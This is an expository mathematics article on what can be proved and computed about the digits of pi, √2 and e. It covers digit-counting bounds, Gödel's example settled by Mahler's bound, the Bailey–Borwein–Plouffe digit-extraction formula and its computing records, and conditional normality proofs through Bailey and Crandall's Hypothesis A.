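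A number can have an exponent of 2 and still be far from normal. The number 0.1101000100000001… has a 1 at decimal places 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and every later power of two, and a 0 everywhere else. A theorem that Jeffrey Shallit published in 1979 implies that this number has exponent 2, the same as e. Yet only 40 of its first trillion decimals are nonzero, and none is a 7. Ruling out expansions this sparse requires a different kind of theorem, and one exists for √2.

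### Counting the 1s in the square root of 2

In binary, √2 begins 1.0110101…. If it is normal in base 2, about half of its first N bits are 1s. In 2004 David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Richard Crandall and Carl Pomerance proved a much smaller lower bound for any irrational algebraic number. The bound depends on the number's degree D, the highest power in the simplest polynomial that has the number as a root. For large N, the number of 1s among the first N bits is at least a constant times N^(1/D). Since √2 has degree 2, its bound is a constant times √N.

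We can derive such a bound for √2 from scratch. Let a be the whole number formed by writing the leading 1 and the first N binary places of √2 without the point, and let s be the number of 1s in a. Since a is below 2ᴺ√2 by less than 1, a² is below 2²ᴺ⁺¹ by less than 2ᴺ⁺². A number slightly below a power of two begins with a long row of 1s in binary, much as 999,968 begins with 9s in decimal. For a², that row contains at least N − 1 1s.

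We can also find an upper bound on the number of 1s in a². Since a is a sum of s different powers of two, squaring it gives s squares and s(s − 1)/2 doubled cross products. Each of these is a power of two, so a² is a sum of s(s + 1)/2 powers of two. A sum of powers of two never has more 1s in binary than it has terms, because two equal powers combine into a single larger one. So s(s + 1)/2 is at least N − 1, and s is at least about √(2N).

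For N equal to a trillion, this guarantees 1,414,213 ones after the point. Normality would lead us to expect N/2, or 500 billion, so the guarantee covers fewer than three in every million of the expected ones. Computers have produced the first trillion bits, so the theorem isn't needed there, but it is useful because it holds at every N. Among the first googol bits, it guarantees about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ ones.

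A similar argument works in decimal. If a is now √2 cut off after N decimals, with the point dropped, then a² starts with a 1 followed by at least N − 1 nines. The digit sum of a product is never more than the product of the digit sums, so the digits of a must add up to at least about 3√N. For a trillion decimals that is 3 million, and since no digit exceeds 9, at least 333,333 of the decimals are not 0. The lopsided number above has only 40, so it fails this test. But the test doesn't distinguish between nonzero digits, and nobody has proved that √2 contains infinitely many 7s.

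These arguments rely on √2 squared being exactly 2. They do not carry over to pi and e, which are not roots of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. For pi, the only comparable guarantee comes from the limit on runs, which puts each nonzero digit at most about 7.1 times as far out as the one before. Even if that limit held from the first decimal place, it would guarantee only about fifteen nonzero digits in the first trillion. For e, the same reasoning gives about forty.

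### Counting different blocks

Another way to measure an expansion's variety is to count the different blocks of each length n that appear in it. A number that is normal in base 10 contains all 10ⁿ possible blocks. Marston Morse and Gustav Hedlund showed in 1938 that if a sequence has no more than n different blocks of some length n, it eventually repeats. The decimals of an irrational number never do, so they contain at least n + 1 different blocks of every length n. For blocks of ten decimals, this guarantees only 11 of the ten billion possible blocks, and nobody has a confirmed result for pi that is much better.

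Boris Adamczewski and Yann Bugeaud proved a much stronger result for irrational algebraic numbers in 2007. In any base, the number of different blocks of n digits that appear in such a number, divided by n, grows without limit as n increases. For √2, the count eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, such as 100n, though it may still be tiny next to 10ⁿ, the number of possible blocks in base 10.

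Their theorem also rules out one kind of shortcut to a remote digit of √2. The shortcut would use a finite automaton, like those in Agafonov's theorem, that reads the number of a place and then gives the digit there. It would need only about a hundred steps to read the decimal number for the googolth place. Such a machine can produce the lopsided number, for example, because it only has to check whether the place number in binary is a single 1 followed by 0s. Every expansion that a finite automaton can produce this way has at most a constant times n different blocks of length n, so by the theorem none can produce the digits of √2. Nobody has proved the same for pi or e, so even a shortcut that takes this little computation remains logically possible for them, though nobody expects one.

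In 2010 Adamczewski proved a weaker result for every number with irrationality exponent 2. The number of different n-digit blocks in such a number exceeds n by an amount that grows without limit as n increases. The result applies to e, and also to pi if OpenAI's proof holds up.

### Gödel's example and Mahler's bound

The bounds on the exponent of pi are strong enough to settle Gödel's example of a probable statement, that some digit other than 0 always lies between the nth and the n²th decimals of pi. Gödel gave the example in a 1951 lecture and held that its probability approaches 1 as we verify it for larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos, whom MacFie quotes, wondered whether it makes sense to ask for which n the probability would exceed 0.999.

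If we treat each unchecked decimal as having an independent one-in-ten chance of being 0, we can answer Boolos's question. There are n² − n − 1 places strictly between the nth and the n²th, so the chance that all of them hold a 0 is 10 to the power −(n² − n − 1). For n = 2 this is one in ten, and for n = 3 it is one in 100,000. (For n = 1 there are no places in between, so the statement has to start at 2.) The later chances are far smaller, so checking n = 2 alone takes the credence past 0.999. If we have checked every case up to n = 42, the remaining chance of failure is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁵, nearly all of it from n = 43.

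This calculation assumes that one in ten is the right chance for each digit, which is what is in doubt. In 1953, two years after the lecture, Mahler proved without that assumption that |π − p/q| > 1/q⁴² for every fraction p/q with q of at least 2. Suppose that for some n all the decimals strictly between places n and n² are 0. Cutting pi off at place n then gives a fraction with denominator 10ⁿ that is within 10 to the power −(n² − 1) of pi. By Mahler's theorem, its distance from pi is more than 10⁻⁴²ⁿ. Both can be true only if n² − 1 is less than 42n, which is false for every n from 43 upwards, so for those n at least one of the decimals is not 0. If the n²th decimal is included in the range, the argument works from n = 42.

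The first 43 decimals of pi settle the remaining cases, from 2 to 42. The only 0 among them is at place 32. For each of these n except 31, the decimal at place n + 1 is therefore a nonzero digit inside the range. For n = 31, the decimal at place 33 is a 2. Gödel's statement is therefore true for every n from 2 upwards, and anyone who has followed the proof should give it a credence of 1. MacFie's concern that the statement might have neither a proof nor a refutation doesn't apply.

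With n = 10⁵⁰, the theorem shows that at least one decimal strictly between place 10⁵⁰ and the googolth place is not 0. Someone who treats those digits as independent, each with a one-in-ten chance of being 0, would give a tiny positive probability to all of them being 0, when the correct probability is zero. The theorem changes that joint probability but not the probability for the googolth digit.

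Mathematicians can now prove more than Gödel asked for. The bound of 7.10 implies that, for every large enough n, pi has a nonzero digit between decimal places n and 8n. Proving that the exponent is 2 would reduce 8n to 3n. But nobody knows how to prove that such a range always contains a 7, even if it extends to n², 10ⁿ or some far larger function of n, because that would also prove that pi has infinitely many 7s, which is still an open problem.

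## Computing the digit instead of guessing it

Arithmetic determines even the remote digits of pi, which no theorem about pi specifies, and the obvious way to find one is to compute all the digits up to it. Since 1995 mathematicians have also known how to compute a single hexadecimal (base-16) digit of pi without the ones before it. Someone who has to give a probability for an uncomputed digit should therefore first check whether a computer could produce it.

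### The Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula

As Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe showed in *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants* (1996), a NASA report that a journal published the following year, pi is the sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of

(1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)].

The term for k = 0 is 3.1333, and the first three terms already add up to 3.14159 when rounded.

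The proof takes only first-year calculus. For x between 0 and 1, the fraction 1/(1 − x⁸) equals 1 + x⁸ + x¹⁶ + …. Multiply this by x to the power j − 1 and integrate term by term from 0 to 1/√2. Apart from a constant factor, the result is the sum of 1/(16ᵏ(8k + j)) over all k, where the 16 appears because the eighth power of 1/√2 is 1/16. Adding up the results for j = 1, 4, 5 and 6 with the weights in the formula, and substituting y = √2·x, leaves

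∫₀¹ 4y/(y² − 2) dy − ∫₀¹ (4y − 8)/(y² − 2y + 2) dy.

The first integral is −2 ln 2 and the second is −2 ln 2 − π. The logarithms cancel and pi remains.

Nobody found the formula this way round. According to Bailey (2006), in *The BBP Algorithm for Pi*, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe first noticed that the old series for the natural logarithm of 2, the sum of 1/(k·2ᵏ), gives binary digits of that number from any starting place. Plouffe then had a computer search for a series of the same type for pi. The program looked for whole-number multiples of known constants that cancel to zero, and the proof came after the answer. (The same formula can be rewritten as an iterated map, which is the starting point for a conditional proof that pi is normal in base 2.)

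### Finding a digit step by step

In hexadecimal, pi is 3.243F6A88…, where A to F stand for 10 to 15. Multiplying by 16 moves the point one place to the right. The fractional part of 16ᵈ·π therefore begins with digit d + 1, and the integer part can be discarded.

Multiplying the series by 16ᵈ gives four sums, one for each j, with terms of the form 16ᵈ⁻ᵏ/(8k + j). When k is at most d, each term is a whole number divided by a fairly small whole number, and only the remainder affects the fractional part. For example, 256/9 is 28 + 4/9, so only the 4/9 matters. Once k exceeds d, each term is less than 1/16 of the one before, so only a few are needed.

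The remainders take little computation even when 16ᵈ⁻ᵏ has trillions of digits, because nobody has to write that number out. Modular exponentiation finds them by repeated squaring and multiplication, keeping only the remainder after each step. For example, to find the remainder of 3¹⁷ on division by 7, we start from 3 and square four times. The squares leave 2, 4, 2 and 4, the last of which is the remainder of 3¹⁶. Multiplying by 3 once more gives 12, which leaves 5. This takes five multiplications, and no number exceeds 16. An exponent of 10¹⁵ needs fewer than a hundred multiplications.

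The whole calculation for d = 3 fits on a page. Each column below shows one of the four sums, and each fraction is a remainder over its divisor.

| | j = 1 | j = 4 | j = 5 | j = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (4,096 divided by j) | 0/1 | 0/4 | 1/5 | 4/6 |
| k = 1 (256 divided by 8 + j) | 4/9 | 4/12 | 9/13 | 4/14 |
| k = 2 (16 divided by 16 + j) | 16/17 | 16/20 | 16/21 | 16/22 |
| k = 3 (1 divided by 24 + j) | 1/25 | 1/28 | 1/29 | 1/30 |
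| All terms from k = 4 on | 0.00199 | 0.00183 | 0.00178 | 0.00173 |
| Fractional part of the total | 0.42762 | 0.17088 | 0.69048 | 0.71472 |

Applying the formula's weights then gives 4 × 0.42762 − 2 × 0.17088 − 0.69048 − 0.71472 = −0.03648. Adding 1 to bring this between 0 and 1 gives 0.9635. Multiplying by 16 gives 15.4, and 15 is F in hexadecimal, so the fourth hexadecimal digit of pi is F. Computing 4,096π directly gives 12,867.9635, which has the same fractional part. Gordon uses the same number in *Вычисление N-го знака* to read off binary digits.

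### Time, memory and rounding

Finding digit n this way requires about n terms in each sum, and each term takes a number of multiplications proportional to the number of digits in n. With schoolbook multiplication, the total time grows like n·(log n)³. Bailey and colleagues concede that this is, in theory, very slightly slower than the fastest methods for computing all of the first n digits, so remote digits still take a long time to compute with the formula.

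This method saves memory because the program holds only a few numbers at a time, none much longer than twice the length of n. Razeto and Rossi report in *Can π generate itself?* (2026) that the 314-trillion-digit computation ran on a server with 1.5 terabytes of working memory and about 2.5 petabytes of disk space. The terms of the formula don't depend on one another, so any number of machines can split them. Bailey computed the digits after the ten-millionth in 51 seconds on one desktop computer from 2006.

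The remainders have to be exact, but the divisions and additions that follow use rounded numbers, and the errors can build up. In the worked example, rounding the four fractional parts to one decimal place gives 4 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.2. Adding 1 to get a fractional part gives 0.8, and 16 × 0.8 is 12.8, so the digit comes out as C instead of F. Rounding to two places gives F.

A real program carries far more places but also adds far more terms. According to the 1996 report, rounding error affects at most log₂(2n) binary digits, or about 25 for the ten-millionth place. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps 53, which leaves roughly seven reliable hexadecimal digits in the worst case, and Bailey typically got nine or more. The stricter limit is that modular exponentiation must be exact. It squares numbers as large as 8d + 6, and in a straightforward 64-bit program those squares no longer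 fit in 53 binary digits once d passes about 11.8 million, so the program needs longer numbers.

However many places the program carries, a tiny upward error can turn a 7 followed by a long row of Fs into an 8 followed by 0s. This is easy to spot in the output, because the digits after the first would be all 0s or all Fs, and a rerun with more precision would show which digit is right. The usual safeguard is to repeat the calculation one place earlier. This changes every remainder, but the two strings of digits must match where they overlap. *Distant decimals of π* (Bertot, 2017) goes further by using Coq, a proof-checking program, to verify both the mathematics and the effect of the rounding.

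Record computations of pi also use the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula as a check. They produce pi in hexadecimal, then convert it to decimal. *The Computation of Previously Inaccessible Digits of π^2 and Catalan's Constant* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2011) describes how Shigeru Kondo and Alexander Yee checked five trillion decimals in 2010. Before converting, they compared hexadecimal digits near the end of their result with digits from the formula. The comparison took 64 hours of a 90-day project.

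### Why it works in base 2 but not in base 10

The formula works equally well in any base that is a power of two, since the digits only group the same bits differently. It offers no real shortcut in base 10, because the remainders can become very long. In base 16 they stay small because 16ᵈ cancels the 16ᵏ in the denominator. To get the decimal digit after place d, we would have to multiply by 10ᵈ, which has only d factors of 2 and so cancels 16ᵏ only up to k = d/4. The terms remain too large to ignore until k is about 0.83d. Between those two values of k, the denominators contain powers of two that grow to about 2.3d binary digits, and the remainders can be just as long. The calculation then takes about as much work as computing every digit.

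Converting afterwards doesn't help, because each decimal digit depends on all the hexadecimal digits before it.

A series for pi with 10ᵏ in place of 16ᵏ would solve the problem, but nobody knows one. Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe searched every base from 2 to 128 for formulas of the same general shape, with coefficients up to a very large bound, and found them only in base 16. Some other constants do have a series with 10ᵏ. For example, the natural logarithm of 9/10 is minus the sum of 1/(k·10ᵏ), and the 1996 report used this series to compute the logarithm's ten-billionth decimal digit.

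In 2004 Jonathan Borwein, David Borwein and Will Galway settled part of this search with a proof. According to the 2011 article, they proved that pi has no series of a certain kind except in bases that are powers of two. These series come from combining arctangents, as in John Machin's 1706 formula, π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239), and contain k only to the first power in their denominators. A base-10 formula of some other kind remains possible. The square of pi has one formula in base 2 and another in base 3, so a constant can have formulas in unrelated bases.

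### Decimal digits without the earlier ones

Some methods extract single decimals of pi, but they are slow. Plouffe (1996), in *On the computation of the n^th decimal digit of various transcendental numbers*, starts from a series for π + 3 whose denominators are the numbers (2k)!/(k!)². This number is 20 for k = 3 and has thirty digits for k = 50, but its prime power factors are never larger than 2k. A fraction with this denominator can therefore be split into fractions with small denominators. For example, 1/20 has the same fractional part as 1/4 + 4/5, which is 1.05. The remainder trick then works on each piece in any base, including 10.

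Plouffe's method takes time that grows like n³·(log n)³, and he calls it "theoretical and not practical". Bellard (1997), in *Computation of the n'th digit of pi in any base in O(n^2)*, reduced this to roughly n², which made it feasible to compute the millionth decimal. Plouffe mentions a later method by Xavier Gourdon that computes the four-millionth in hours.

*A formula for the n'th digit of π and π^n* (Plouffe, 2022) gives a more recent formula, which recovers pi from the nth Bernoulli number, one of a sequence of fractions that appear in formulas for sums of powers. The basic version takes the nth root of 2·n!/(2ⁿBₙ), where n is even and Bₙ is the Bernoulli number without its sign. Four correction factors, one for each of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, reduce the error to around 11⁻ⁿ, small enough to read off the nth decimal. But someone must first compute the Bernoulli number. The largest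 that anyone had computed when Plouffe wrote was the hundred-millionth, which has hundreds of millions of digits, so the formula could reach only the hundred-millionth decimal.

All these places lie deep inside the known digits. Yee's benchmarks in *y-cruncher*, the page for the program behind most recent records, show a 16-core desktop processor computing the first billion decimals of pi in under 15 seconds. At the edge of the known decimals, a method whose time grows like n² would need about 10²⁹ steps for a single digit, so people still have to compute all the earlier decimals of pi to learn a new one.

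### Which places are within reach

The decimals up to the 314 trillionth are public. Razeto and Rossi describe the 628 files, which take up more than 130 terabytes. Each file holds about 500 billion digits, so anyone who wants a particular digit needs only one. The computation finished in November 2025. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) also confirms 314 trillion digits, although the headline has 340 by mistake. No larger computation had appeared in Yee's list of records by 25 October 2026. The list also gives 35 trillion decimals for e and 28 trillion for the square root of 2.

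Some digits past the stored ones are still unknown but could be computed, and in hexadecimal this range is long. The 314 trillion stored decimals correspond to about 261 trillion hexadecimal digits, and extraction has reached positions hundreds of times further out, as these runs show.

| Year | Who | Hexadecimal place | Computing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe | 10 billion | spare time on NASA workstations |
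| 1997 | Fabrice Bellard | 250 billion | 12 days on 20 workstations |
| 2000 | Colin Percival | 250 trillion | 250 processor-years on 1,734 machines |
| 2010 | Tsz-Wo Sze | 500 trillion | about 500 processor-years |
| 2016 | Daisuke Takahashi | 100 quadrillion | 13 days on 512 supercomputer nodes |

Percival computed the quadrillionth binary digit of pi, which is 0, without computing the digits before it. A quadrillion binary digits correspond to 301 trillion decimals, so the April 2025 record of 300 trillion fell just short of that position. The 314-trillion computation reached it a quarter of a century after Percival's result.

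The furthest digit that anybody seems to have extracted is still the one that Takahashi (2016) announced. He computed 32 digits from place 10¹⁷ and another 32 from the place before it, using a faster formula of the same type by Bellard. The two runs agreed on 23 digits from place 10¹⁷ onwards, and the first of these is an A. Anybody who trusts the check should give A a credence very close to 1, and a 7 almost none. For place 10¹⁶, which lies well outside the stored digits, one sixteenth is reasonable only until somebody runs the program. In proportion to Takahashi's run, that would take about 32 hours on the same 512 nodes. (Whether the answer is worth so much machine time is another matter.)

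His 512 nodes were a sixteenth of the machine. The whole machine, running for a year, would reach about place 4 × 10¹⁹. But such a run yields only a few dozen digits, so nearly every hexadecimal digit between the stored digits and that limit will stay unknown unless somebody computes it specifically.

Far fewer decimal digits are within reach, because computing one requires computing all the digits before it. Yee guesses that runs longer than two or three years make no sense, since someone who waited for faster hardware would finish sooner. At the speed of the 2025 record, a three-year run would produce roughly three quadrillion decimals, if disk storage can be made ten times larger. The digits of e and the square root of 2 also require a full computation, in every base. Gordon lists fast extraction of their binary digits as an open problem. Plouffe's splitting method fails for e because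 the denominators in the usual series for e are factorials, which contain very high powers of 2.

People have often underestimated how far pi could be computed. According to the 2011 article, Daniel Shanks, who had computed more than 100,000 digits, said in 1963 that a billion would be "forever impossible". Others had computed a billion by 1989. That year, Roger Penrose wrote that humanity would probably never know whether ten consecutive 7s occur in pi. Yasumasa Kanada found them in 1997, beginning at place 22,869,046,249, and Penrose changed the number of 7s to twenty in his next edition.

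### What a googol operations would take

The googolth decimal place of pi is more than 10⁸⁵ times further out than the last known one, whereas Shanks's billion digits lay about ten thousand times beyond his own record.

The fastest supercomputers carry out around 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. At that speed, a googol operations take 10⁸² seconds, or about 3 × 10⁷⁴ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A billion such machines together would still need 3 × 10⁶⁵ years. These times are underestimates, because they assume one operation per digit and every known method needs many more.

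Physics limits how much better hardware can help. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at the temperature of deep space takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. Erasing a googol bits would therefore take about 3 × 10⁷⁷ joules, some ten million times the energy released by converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid this energy requirement, but they would still have to carry out the steps.

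The difficulty of computing the googolth digit depends on the base. In hexadecimal, the longest numbers in the calculation would have about 670 binary digits, which a pocket calculator could hold, so time is the only obstacle. In decimal, the fast methods also compute every earlier digit. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing one digit per atom would hold only one part in 10²⁰ of the result. Bellard's method avoids this storage but needs something like 10²⁰⁰ steps.

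### Whether a shortcut could exist

All these estimates assume today's known methods. A googol has only 333 binary digits, so a method whose steps grew as the cube of that length would find the googolth digit of pi in about 37 million steps, well under a second on a laptop. Champernowne's number has a method of this kind, which is how half a page of working could produce its googolth digit. For pi, every known method of finding the nth digit takes a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to n, and so exponentially in the length of n.

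Complexity theorists classify a problem by how the work grows with the length of the input, which here is the number of digits in n. This makes sense only for a method that handles every n, because for any single n there is a program that just prints the right digit. By this measure, computing a digit with the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula takes little memory but, as far as anyone knows, a great deal of time.

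The formula is hard to use at the googolth place only because there are about a googol terms to add. Each term is quick to compute. Adding a vast number of such terms is equivalent to counting the solutions of a puzzle when any one solution is easy to check. A device that could do such counting instantly could produce a hexadecimal digit of pi with a modest amount of further work, unless an enormous row of 0s or Fs followed the digit, because rounding could then change it. The proven theorems about runs of repeated digits are far too weak to rule out such a row.

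Work by the complexity theorist Eric Allender and co-authors leads to a bound that doesn't need this proviso and also covers decimal digits. It places the problem in the counting hierarchy, a tower of classes in which a method on one level may call on a counting device for problems from the level below. This upper bound limits how hard the nth digit can be to compute, but the digit may still be easy.

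Nobody has proved that the digit is hard to compute. The 1996 report mentions the common belief that finding the dth digit is "really no easier than computing all of the first d digits", and adds that this would probably be very hard to prove. One reason is that the problem belongs to the counting hierarchy, where every problem can be solved with an amount of memory that grows only as a power of the input's length. A proof that no fast method finds the nth digit of pi would therefore also prove that some problems solvable within that memory limit can't be solved within the same kind of limit on time. Theorists write that claim as P ≠ PSPACE, and have tried for half a century to prove it without success.

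## Conditional proofs of normality and numbers built to be normal

The Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula also leads to the closest thing anyone has to a proof that pi is normal. *On the Random Character of Fundamental Constant Expansions* (Bailey and Crandall, 2001) turns the formula into a simple rule that generates a sequence of fractions, and shows that pi is normal in base 2 if a conjecture about such rules is true. The result leaves open how much more confident someone who already expects pi to be normal should become.

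### Normality as an even spread of fractional parts

For any number x, the fractional part of 10ⁿx begins with decimal n + 1 of x, just as the fractional part of 16ⁿx, written in hexadecimal, begins with hexadecimal digit n + 1 after the point. For pi, the fractional parts of 10ⁿx are 0.14159…, 0.4159…, 0.159… and so on. Decimal n + 1 is a 7 exactly when the fractional part is at least 0.7 and below 0.8, and decimals n + 1 and n + 2 are 37 exactly when it is at least 0.37 and below 0.38.

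A sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 is equidistributed if, for any c and d, the share of its first N terms that fall between c and d approaches d − c as N grows. A number x is normal in base b exactly when the fractional parts of x, bx, b²x and so on are equidistributed.

If the fractional parts are equidistributed, the interval for each block of k digits contains a share b⁻ᵏ of them, so x is normal by definition. Conversely, suppose x is normal. Any interval from c to d contains a row of these small intervals and fits inside a slightly longer row, and the two rows differ in length by at most 2b⁻ᵏ. Since k can be as large as we like, the share between c and d must equal d − c.

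Hermann Weyl proved that the multiples x, 2x, 3x and so on have equidistributed fractional parts for every irrational x. This doesn't imply that every irrational number is normal, because normality in a given base depends only on the multiples by powers of that base. In base 10 these are x, 10x, 100x and so on, which make up only seven of the first million multiples.

### Turning the series for log 2 into a map

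The natural logarithm of 2, written log 2, is the sum of 1/(k·2ᵏ) over k = 1, 2, 3, …. Multiply this series by 2ⁿ and add up only the terms up to k = n. Moving from n − 1 to n doubles this partial sum and adds 1/n. If we keep only fractional parts, we get a map that starts at x₀ = 0 and continues with

xₙ = the fractional part of 2xₙ₋₁ + 1/n.

The terms after k = n form a tail that is less than 1/(n + 1). The fractional part of 2ⁿ·log 2 is xₙ plus this tail, minus 1 if the sum passes 1. The first eight steps show the tail shrinking. In each row, the next binary digit is 1 if the value is at least one half and 0 otherwise.

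| n | xₙ | Fractional part of 2ⁿ·log 2 | Digit from the map | True digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.386 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0.773 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0.545 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 11/12 = 0.917 | 0.090 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/30 = 0.033 | 0.181 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7/30 = 0.233 | 0.361 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 64/105 = 0.610 | 0.723 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 289/840 = 0.344 | 0.446 | 0 | 0 |

Bailey and Crandall found that the map gives the wrong binary digit at 15 of the first 200 places, but at only one between places 5,000 and 8,000. This is roughly what we would expect if the values of xₙ were evenly spread. The tail changes the digit only if xₙ lies just below one half or just below 1, which should then happen with probability about 2/n. Adding these probabilities gives about ten errors in the first 200 places and about one in the later range.

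Because the tail shrinks to zero, the two sequences get arbitrarily close, so if either is equidistributed, both are. Log 2 is therefore normal in base 2 exactly when the map's values are equidistributed.

### The map for pi

The formula for pi gives a similar map in base 16. At each step, we multiply the last value by 16, add

rₙ = (120n² − 89n + 16)/(512n⁴ − 1024n³ + 712n² − 206n + 21),

and keep the fractional part. This fraction is the formula's bracket for k = n − 1, written over a common denominator. Starting from 0, the map gives 0.1333, 0.2628, 0.2464 and 0.9627. Multiplying each value by 16 and dropping the fraction gives 2, 4, 3 and F, the first four hexadecimal digits of pi.

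The map seems to give every digit correctly. Bailey and Crandall ran it for more than 100,000 hexadecimal digits without finding an error, and they conjecture that there are none. For pi, the added amounts shrink like 1/n² instead of 1/n, so the expected number of errors over the infinite expansion is about 0.25. Nearly all of that comes from the first few places. Beyond place 100,000, the expected number is about 0.0000025.

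### Hypothesis A

Bailey and Crandall conjectured that the sequences defined below behave in one of two ways. Let b be a whole number of at least 2, and let rₙ = p(n)/q(n), where p and q are polynomials with whole-number coefficients, p is not identically zero and has a lower degree than q, and q(n) is not zero for any positive whole number n. Start at x₀ = 0 and let xₙ be the fractional part of bxₙ₋₁ + rₙ. According to their conjecture, called Hypothesis A, every such sequence either is equidistributed or has a finite attractor. A finite attractor is a finite set of points such that, for any positive distance, the sequence eventually stays within that distance of the set, with 0 and 1 counted as the same point.

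For example, b = 2 and rₙ = 2/n − 1/(n + 1) give a finite attractor. The map produces the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, which approach 1. The sum of rₙ/2ⁿ is exactly 1 because each term cancels part of the next.

Bailey and Crandall prove, without assuming Hypothesis A, that a map of this kind has a finite attractor exactly when θ, the sum of rₙ/bⁿ, is rational. If the map has a finite attractor, the fractional parts of bⁿθ settle near the same points. But multiplying by b also multiplies any small distance from those points by b, so a sequence that was only close to them would soon move away. The sequence must therefore eventually land on them exactly, and then the digits of θ repeat.

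Log 2 is irrational, so its map has no finite attractor. If Hypothesis A is true, the map's values must then be equidistributed, which makes log 2 normal in base 2. By the same argument, Hypothesis A implies that pi is normal in base 16, and therefore also in base 2, because each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits.

Hypothesis A also implies that log 2 is normal in base 3, through another series, and that the logarithm of 9/10 is normal in base 10. But it doesn't imply that pi is normal in base 10, because nobody knows a suitable series for pi in powers of ten. It doesn't cover e or the square root of 2 either. Bailey and Crandall have maps for 1/√e and √2 in base 4, but the amounts those maps add are not ratios of polynomials in n.

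The starting point also matters, because doubling and adding 1/n does not always spread the values evenly. If we start the map for log 2 at 1 − log 2 instead of 0, its values converge to 0.

### Why the link between the maps is not enough

*On the Normality of Arithmetical Constants* (Lagarias 2001) shows that this link between a number's digits and a map holds for every real number. The link requires only that the number equal a sum of terms εₙ/bⁿ in which εₙ shrinks to zero, and every real number can be written this way. One way is to take the number's digits from place n² up to the place before (n + 1)² and let εₙ be bⁿ times what those digits contribute. Then εₙ shrinks very quickly, and the values of the map that adds εₙ get closer and closer to the fractional parts of bⁿ times the number.

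This works for every number, including irrational numbers that aren't normal, for which the map's values neither settle on finitely many points nor spread evenly. Hypothesis A would therefore be false if it allowed every shrinking sequence of added amounts. If it is true, it must depend on some special property of ratios of polynomials.

Bailey and Crandall give an example just outside their hypothesis, the sum of n/2^(n²). Its binary expansion contains each whole number n, ending at place n², with 0s in between. Every finite block of binary digits appears in the expansion because it occurs inside some whole number. But the gaps grow much faster than the lengths of the numbers between them, and only 4,938 of the first million binary digits are 1s.

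How fast the added amounts shrink doesn't distinguish normal numbers from others. In this example they shrink faster than exponentially, but they also shrink slightly faster than exponentially in Bailey and Crandall's expression for the binary version of Champernowne's number, which is normal in base 2. Lagarias saw no strong evidence that Hypothesis A should apply to any particular class of numbers.

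His result also weakens a claim Bailey made about the conditional proof in Berkeley Lab's *Are the digits of pi random?* (2001). Bailey said the work had at least shown why the digits of pi and log 2 look random, because a type of chaotic generator closely approximates them. But a generator of the same general type approximates every number just as closely, including numbers whose binary digits are nearly all 0s.

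### Furstenberg's conjecture

Lagarias compares Hypothesis A with a conjecture by Hillel Furstenberg that also allows only two cases, one finite and one evenly distributed. The conjecture concerns distributions of points between 0 and 1 that stay the same when a map is applied to the points. For example, if we draw a point uniformly, double it and keep the fractional part, the result is again uniformly distributed.

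Doubling also leaves many other distributions unchanged. One puts half its weight on 1/3 and half on 2/3, which doubling swaps. Others are much more irregular. Lagarias cites a result that uncountably many starting points stay between 1/25 and 24/25 however often we double them. None of these starting points is normal in base 2, because repeated doubling would take a normal number into every interval.

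Furstenberg asked which distributions of a number's fractional part stay the same when the number is multiplied by either of two integers, such as 2 and 3, that have no power in common. He conjectured that, apart from mixtures, only the uniform distribution and distributions on finitely many points do. Mathematicians have partly proved this by showing that any exception must have zero entropy, which means that the earlier digits of a point drawn from it almost always determine the next one.

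Lagarias knew of no proof that either conjecture implies the other. He suggested looking for a connection among constants with suitable series in two unrelated bases. Log 2 has such a series in base 2 and another in base 9. Pi squared also has such a pair, but nobody knows of a pair for pi.

Even for log 2, Furstenberg's conjecture would not be enough to prove normality in base 2. The conjecture applies only to distributions that are unchanged by both doubling and multiplication by 3. If the fractional parts of 2ⁿ·log 2 have a limiting distribution, doubling leaves it unchanged, but nobody has shown that multiplication by 3 does too.

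### Numbers built to be normal

If we keep only the terms of the series for log 2 in which k is a power of 3, we get a number that mathematicians have proved normal in base 2. This number is

α = 1/(3·2³) + 1/(9·2⁹) + 1/(27·2²⁷) + … = 0.04188368….

In 1973, R. G. Stoneham proved that the sum of 1/(3ᵏ·2^(3ᵏ)) is normal in base 2. Bailey and Crandall extended his theorem in *Random Generators and Normal Numbers* (2002), proving that the sum of 1/(cᵏ·b^(cᵏ)) is normal in base b for any whole numbers b and c greater than 1 that have no common factor.

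The map for α doubles its value at every step, and also adds 1/n when n is 3, 9, 27 and so on. It stays at 0 until n = 3, then alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. At n = 9 it adds 1/9 and moves to 4/9. It then cycles through 4/9, 8/9, 7/9, 5/9, 1/9 and 2/9 three times before n = 27. In general, from n = 3ᵏ until just before n = 3ᵏ⁺¹, the map visits every fraction with denominator 3ᵏ in lowest terms exactly three times.

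A simpler proof uses a test that *A “Hot-Spot” Proof of Normality for the Alpha Constants* (Bailey, 2005) applied to these numbers. A number is normal in base b if, for some constant C, no interval receives more than C times its fair share of the fractional parts in the long run. An interval of length L contains at most 3ᵏL + 1 fractions with denominator 3ᵏ, and the map visits each at most three times in that stretch. Adding the stretches up to k = K gives fewer than 4.5·3ᴷL + 3K visits, out of at least 3ᴷ steps. In the long run, no interval gets more than 4.5 times its fair share, so α is normal in base 2.

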